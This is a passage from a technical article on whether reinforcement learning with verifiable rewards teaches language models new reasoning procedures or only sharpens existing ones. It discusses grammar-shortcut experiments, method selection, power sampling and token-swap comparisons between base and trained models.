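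A second experiment varied how much the model saw of a particular setting in pretraining. One setting appeared with problems of up to 20 operations, and a rarer one appeared only with problems of two operations. Reward training then used both settings at all lengths. When the rarer setting made up 0% or 0.1% of pretraining, the model did not learn to solve its longer problems. At 1%, the model learned to solve them, even at 20 operations. It had to know the simplest problems in that setting from pretraining, but it did not need to have seen the long ones there. One percent was about 100 million tokens, and few specialized subjects make up that large a share of a real pretraining set.

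Pretraining can also be followed by supervised training on problems at the edge of the model's ability. Combining this with reinforcement learning beat reinforcement learning alone by 10.8% on the hardest problems, using the same total computation. Giving most of the computation to reinforcement learning worked best on those problems, while a larger supervised share worked best on problems just beyond the pretraining range.

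### Shortcuts that nobody demonstrated

In those experiments, the model learned to combine familiar steps into longer sequences. Abdulsalam and colleagues looked for new kinds of steps. They pretrained a small model from scratch on a made-up grammar in which each letter can expand into certain strings and those strings can contract back into the letter. If b expands into dff, the model may replace dff with b. The pretraining examples showed only single replacements. During reinforcement learning, the model had to contract a long word to a particular letter within 256 tokens.

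On harder problems, even the shortest solution using single replacements exceeded that limit, so the model needed shortcuts. The researchers knew every rule, so they could check each step the model wrote. A shortcut was valid if it followed from some sequence of rules, and invalid otherwise. For example, the model could validly replace bae with a in one step by combining "ae becomes c" with "bc becomes a". The reward checked only the layout and the final letter, so it did not distinguish valid shortcuts from invalid ones.

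Early in training, the model succeeded mostly with single replacements. Valid shortcuts began to spread after about 5,000 training iterations and outnumbered single replacements by about iteration 12,500. The base model solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels in 1,024 attempts each, while the trained model could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts. By the end, the trained model mostly reused shortcuts it had found earlier rather than finding one by chance each time.

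Fine-tuning on successful answers produced many more invalid shortcuts than GRPO did. Fine-tuning copies every step in a successful answer, including steps that didn't help, while GRPO also learns from failures. If an invalid step appears in a quarter of successful answers but three quarters of failed ones, GRPO makes it less likely, but fine-tuning still copies it from the successful answers that contain it.

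A later experiment repeated the test with Qwen3-4B on logic circuits. The model first learned from examples to remove one gate at a time. It then solved 39 of 40 circuits whose solutions fitted within the limit but rarely solved larger ones, even with 1,024 attempts. After reward training with GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 at four increasing levels of difficulty, with 16 attempts at each. All of these solutions used at least one valid shortcut. On seven of nine circuits, the model also correctly applied a type of shortcut that neither the examples nor the reward training had required.

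This is the clearest evidence that reward can produce a procedure the model was never shown. But much of the difficulty comes from the token limit. With a higher limit, the model might solve the same problems one replacement at a time, so the new skill is a faster way to do what it could already do in small steps. Shortcuts also spread only if contractions had often followed one another in the pretraining data. When contractions were about as common but more scattered, few shortcuts developed.

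Sun and colleagues found a similar limit in their bouncing-ball test. The trained model could combine familiar complications but failed on periodic paths that required a different approach.

### Picking the right method

Training can also produce a large gain without any new procedure, by teaching the model when to use each method. Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested this with their relabelled arithmetic. Some problems gave a starting number and a list of operations, and asked for the result. Others gave the result and asked for the starting number. The researchers taught models to work forward through the operations, backward from the end, or in either direction at random. They then applied GRPO to longer problems, with the following accuracy on those problems:

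| Methods in the supervised examples | Before GRPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Backward only | 24.5% | 50.8% |
| Forward only | 57.0% | 58.3% |
| Both | 47.0% | 95.7% |

The model with both methods learned within about 40 training steps to work forward on the first kind of problem and backward on the second. Models with only one method never developed the other, but GRPO did improve existing methods. It raised the backward-only model's accuracy on problems that suit working backward from 38.9% to 96.0%, but only when the training problems were longer than the supervised examples.

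A model that picks at random between two good methods will usually try the right one within a few attempts. Better selection therefore looks like sharpening on a pass@k curve, even though the model has learned something useful about which method suits which problem.

### Sharpening without training

If RLVR only made the base model's likely answers more likely, changing how we sample from the base model should have the same effect. *Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) proposed a way to do this called power sampling, which draws each complete answer in proportion to its base-model probability raised to a power greater than one.

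Power sampling sharpens the distribution over complete answers, whereas lowering the temperature sharpens one token at a time. Suppose a model has one possible answer that begins with opening A, with probability 0.4, and three that begin with opening B, with probability 0.2 each. Squaring the probabilities of the openings gives 0.16 for A and 0.36 for B, so a low temperature favours B. Squaring the probabilities of the complete answers gives 0.16 for A and 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 for B, so power sampling favours A, which leads to the most probable answer.

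No one can list every possible answer, so the method approximates this distribution. It writes part of an answer, picks a random point in it, rewrites everything after that point, and keeps or rejects the new version based on how probable each version is. It repeats this many times as the answer grows. Karan and Du report that power sampling nearly matched GRPO on MATH-500 and beat it on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, without GRPO's loss of variety.

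Zhang and colleagues got much weaker results on other models. On MATH-500, power sampling recovered 18% to 27% of the gain from RLVR, depending on the model. On AIME, it gave no consistent improvement over ordinary sampling. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the share of AIME responses that never reached a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4% with power sampling, and the share that ended in repetition nearly doubled. Repetitive text can be very probable, so favouring probable answers may have increased repetition.

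These failures don't show that RLVR does more than sharpen in the sense used here. Power sampling favours answers to which the model assigns high probability, while RLVR favours answers that pass the checker, and on hard problems these often differ. The failures are also a limited test of what perfect power sampling could achieve, because the approximation is slow and works badly on long answers.

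### Changing one token in 25

Zhang and colleagues then used the hybrid of their base and trained models to find where in each answer the gain arose. Wherever the two models disagreed about the most likely next token, the hybrid used the trained model's first choice. This replaced about 4% of tokens and recovered 90.5% of the gain on the 120 AIME problems, although the uncertainty range is 77% to 109%.

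| Who chooses the tokens | AIME pass@1 |
|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% |
| Base model after the opening "Alright" | 13.2% |
| Same opening, with the base model's first choice wherever the models disagree | 14.7% |
| Hybrid, with the trained model's first choice there | 18.4% |
| Trained model | 19.3% |

The opening accounts for 35% of the gain. Replacing random sampling with a deterministic choice where the models disagree adds only a little more. Most of the remaining gain depends on which token the trained model picks.

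Zhang and colleagues examined those tokens in 38 correct hybrid answers to problems that the base model had failed 16 times. About three-quarters of the replacements changed ordinary words, and only 2.6% were openings or signs of rechecking such as "Wait". The word "Wait" helps only in the right place. Forcing the base model to write it at points chosen by a fixed rule cut accuracy to 4.5%. Under another rule, all 282 answers with six or more forced uses were wrong, although the trained model writes the word nearly six times per answer.

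*Sparse but Critical* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, found the same pattern in a 32-billion-parameter model. On the trained model's answers to AIME problems, the base and trained models' predictions were almost identical at more than 83% of positions after training with DAPO, and at more than 98% after training with SimpleRL. Supervised fine-tuning changed many more positions. Swapping tokens also worked in reverse. Putting a few of the base model's choices into the trained model's answers lowered accuracy to the base model's level.

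### How much can a few tokens carry?

Hybrid answers average about 6,200 tokens, so four percent is still many replacements. The 38 correct answers each contained about 240 that changed the text. As with the perplexity comparisons, a few rare choices among them could produce a solution that the base model would practically never write, or most of them could be minor rewording.

Most tokens in a solution depend little on the method. After "7 × 8 =", any competent model writes 56, whatever method it is using. The comparison in *Sparse but Critical* also gives the base model the trained model's text up to each point, so the base model only has to continue a plan already in the text. Its agreement with the trained model shows that it can carry out most of the plan one token at a time, but not that it would have come up with the plan itself.

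The same paper reports that training mostly moves probability among tokens that the base model already considered plausible. That doesn't rule out new procedures either, because every shortcut in the grammar experiment used letters that the base model wrote all the time. Sparse changes don't rule out plain sharpening, since power sampling also departs from ordinary sampling mainly at a small number of uncertain points (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026, *Sample Where You Struggle*).

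At 256 attempts, the hybrid solved 67.5% of the AIME problems, compared with about 61.5% for either model alone. Choosing one of the two models at random for each whole answer, mostly the trained one, also solved only 61.5%. This suggests that the trained model's choices help with more problems when they are combined with the base model's varied output within an answer. But the hybrid's lead over the base model could still be chance, and the hybrid runs both models at every step. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the result shows reasoning unavailable to the base model.

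Du and colleagues transferred a gain from reinforcement learning to the base model by changing its internal activity instead of its tokens. They identified the features that a short reinforcement learning run had strengthened most and added them to the base model. This raised the share of correct, properly formatted answers to 19.2%, about the same as after reinforcement learning. Most of the added features concerned layout, such as step breaks and mathematical notation, which is consistent with the gain being mostly in formatting.

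### Where training narrows the options

The choice of a first step can hide a skill as well as reveal one. In their Countdown study, Zhou and Li split the chance of solving a problem through a particular opening into two parts:

P(solve through the opening) = P(start with it) × P(finish correctly once started)

For example, with the numbers 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, one solution starts with 9 − 5 and another with 7 × 4. A computer can list every solution, so the researchers could see which ones the model stopped using.

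Nearly all the narrowing was in the part of the solution before the first calculation. Between the early and late versions of the model in one run, the tokens before the first operation in valid solutions became about 90 times less likely on average, while later tokens became about 1.3 times less likely. The model also got better at finishing solutions. When Zhou and Li supplied the first number and operation, its success rate rose from 11.3% early in training to 21.2% late in training.

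Prompting for a different method did not recover the lost solutions, but blending part of the late network with its step-50 version did recover them, raising the share of solutions found by 37% without lowering pass@1. Zhou and Li also found early narrowing in 7- and 14-billion-parameter models on six mathematics benchmarks, although the later steps became a second obstacle on longer problems.

A trained model may therefore still have the skill needed for a problem it no longer solves. For newly solved problems, we can reverse the same test by giving the base model the trained model's first step. If the base model then finishes as often as the trained one, training mainly changed which first step the model takes. If the base model still fails, training also taught the model something about how to continue.
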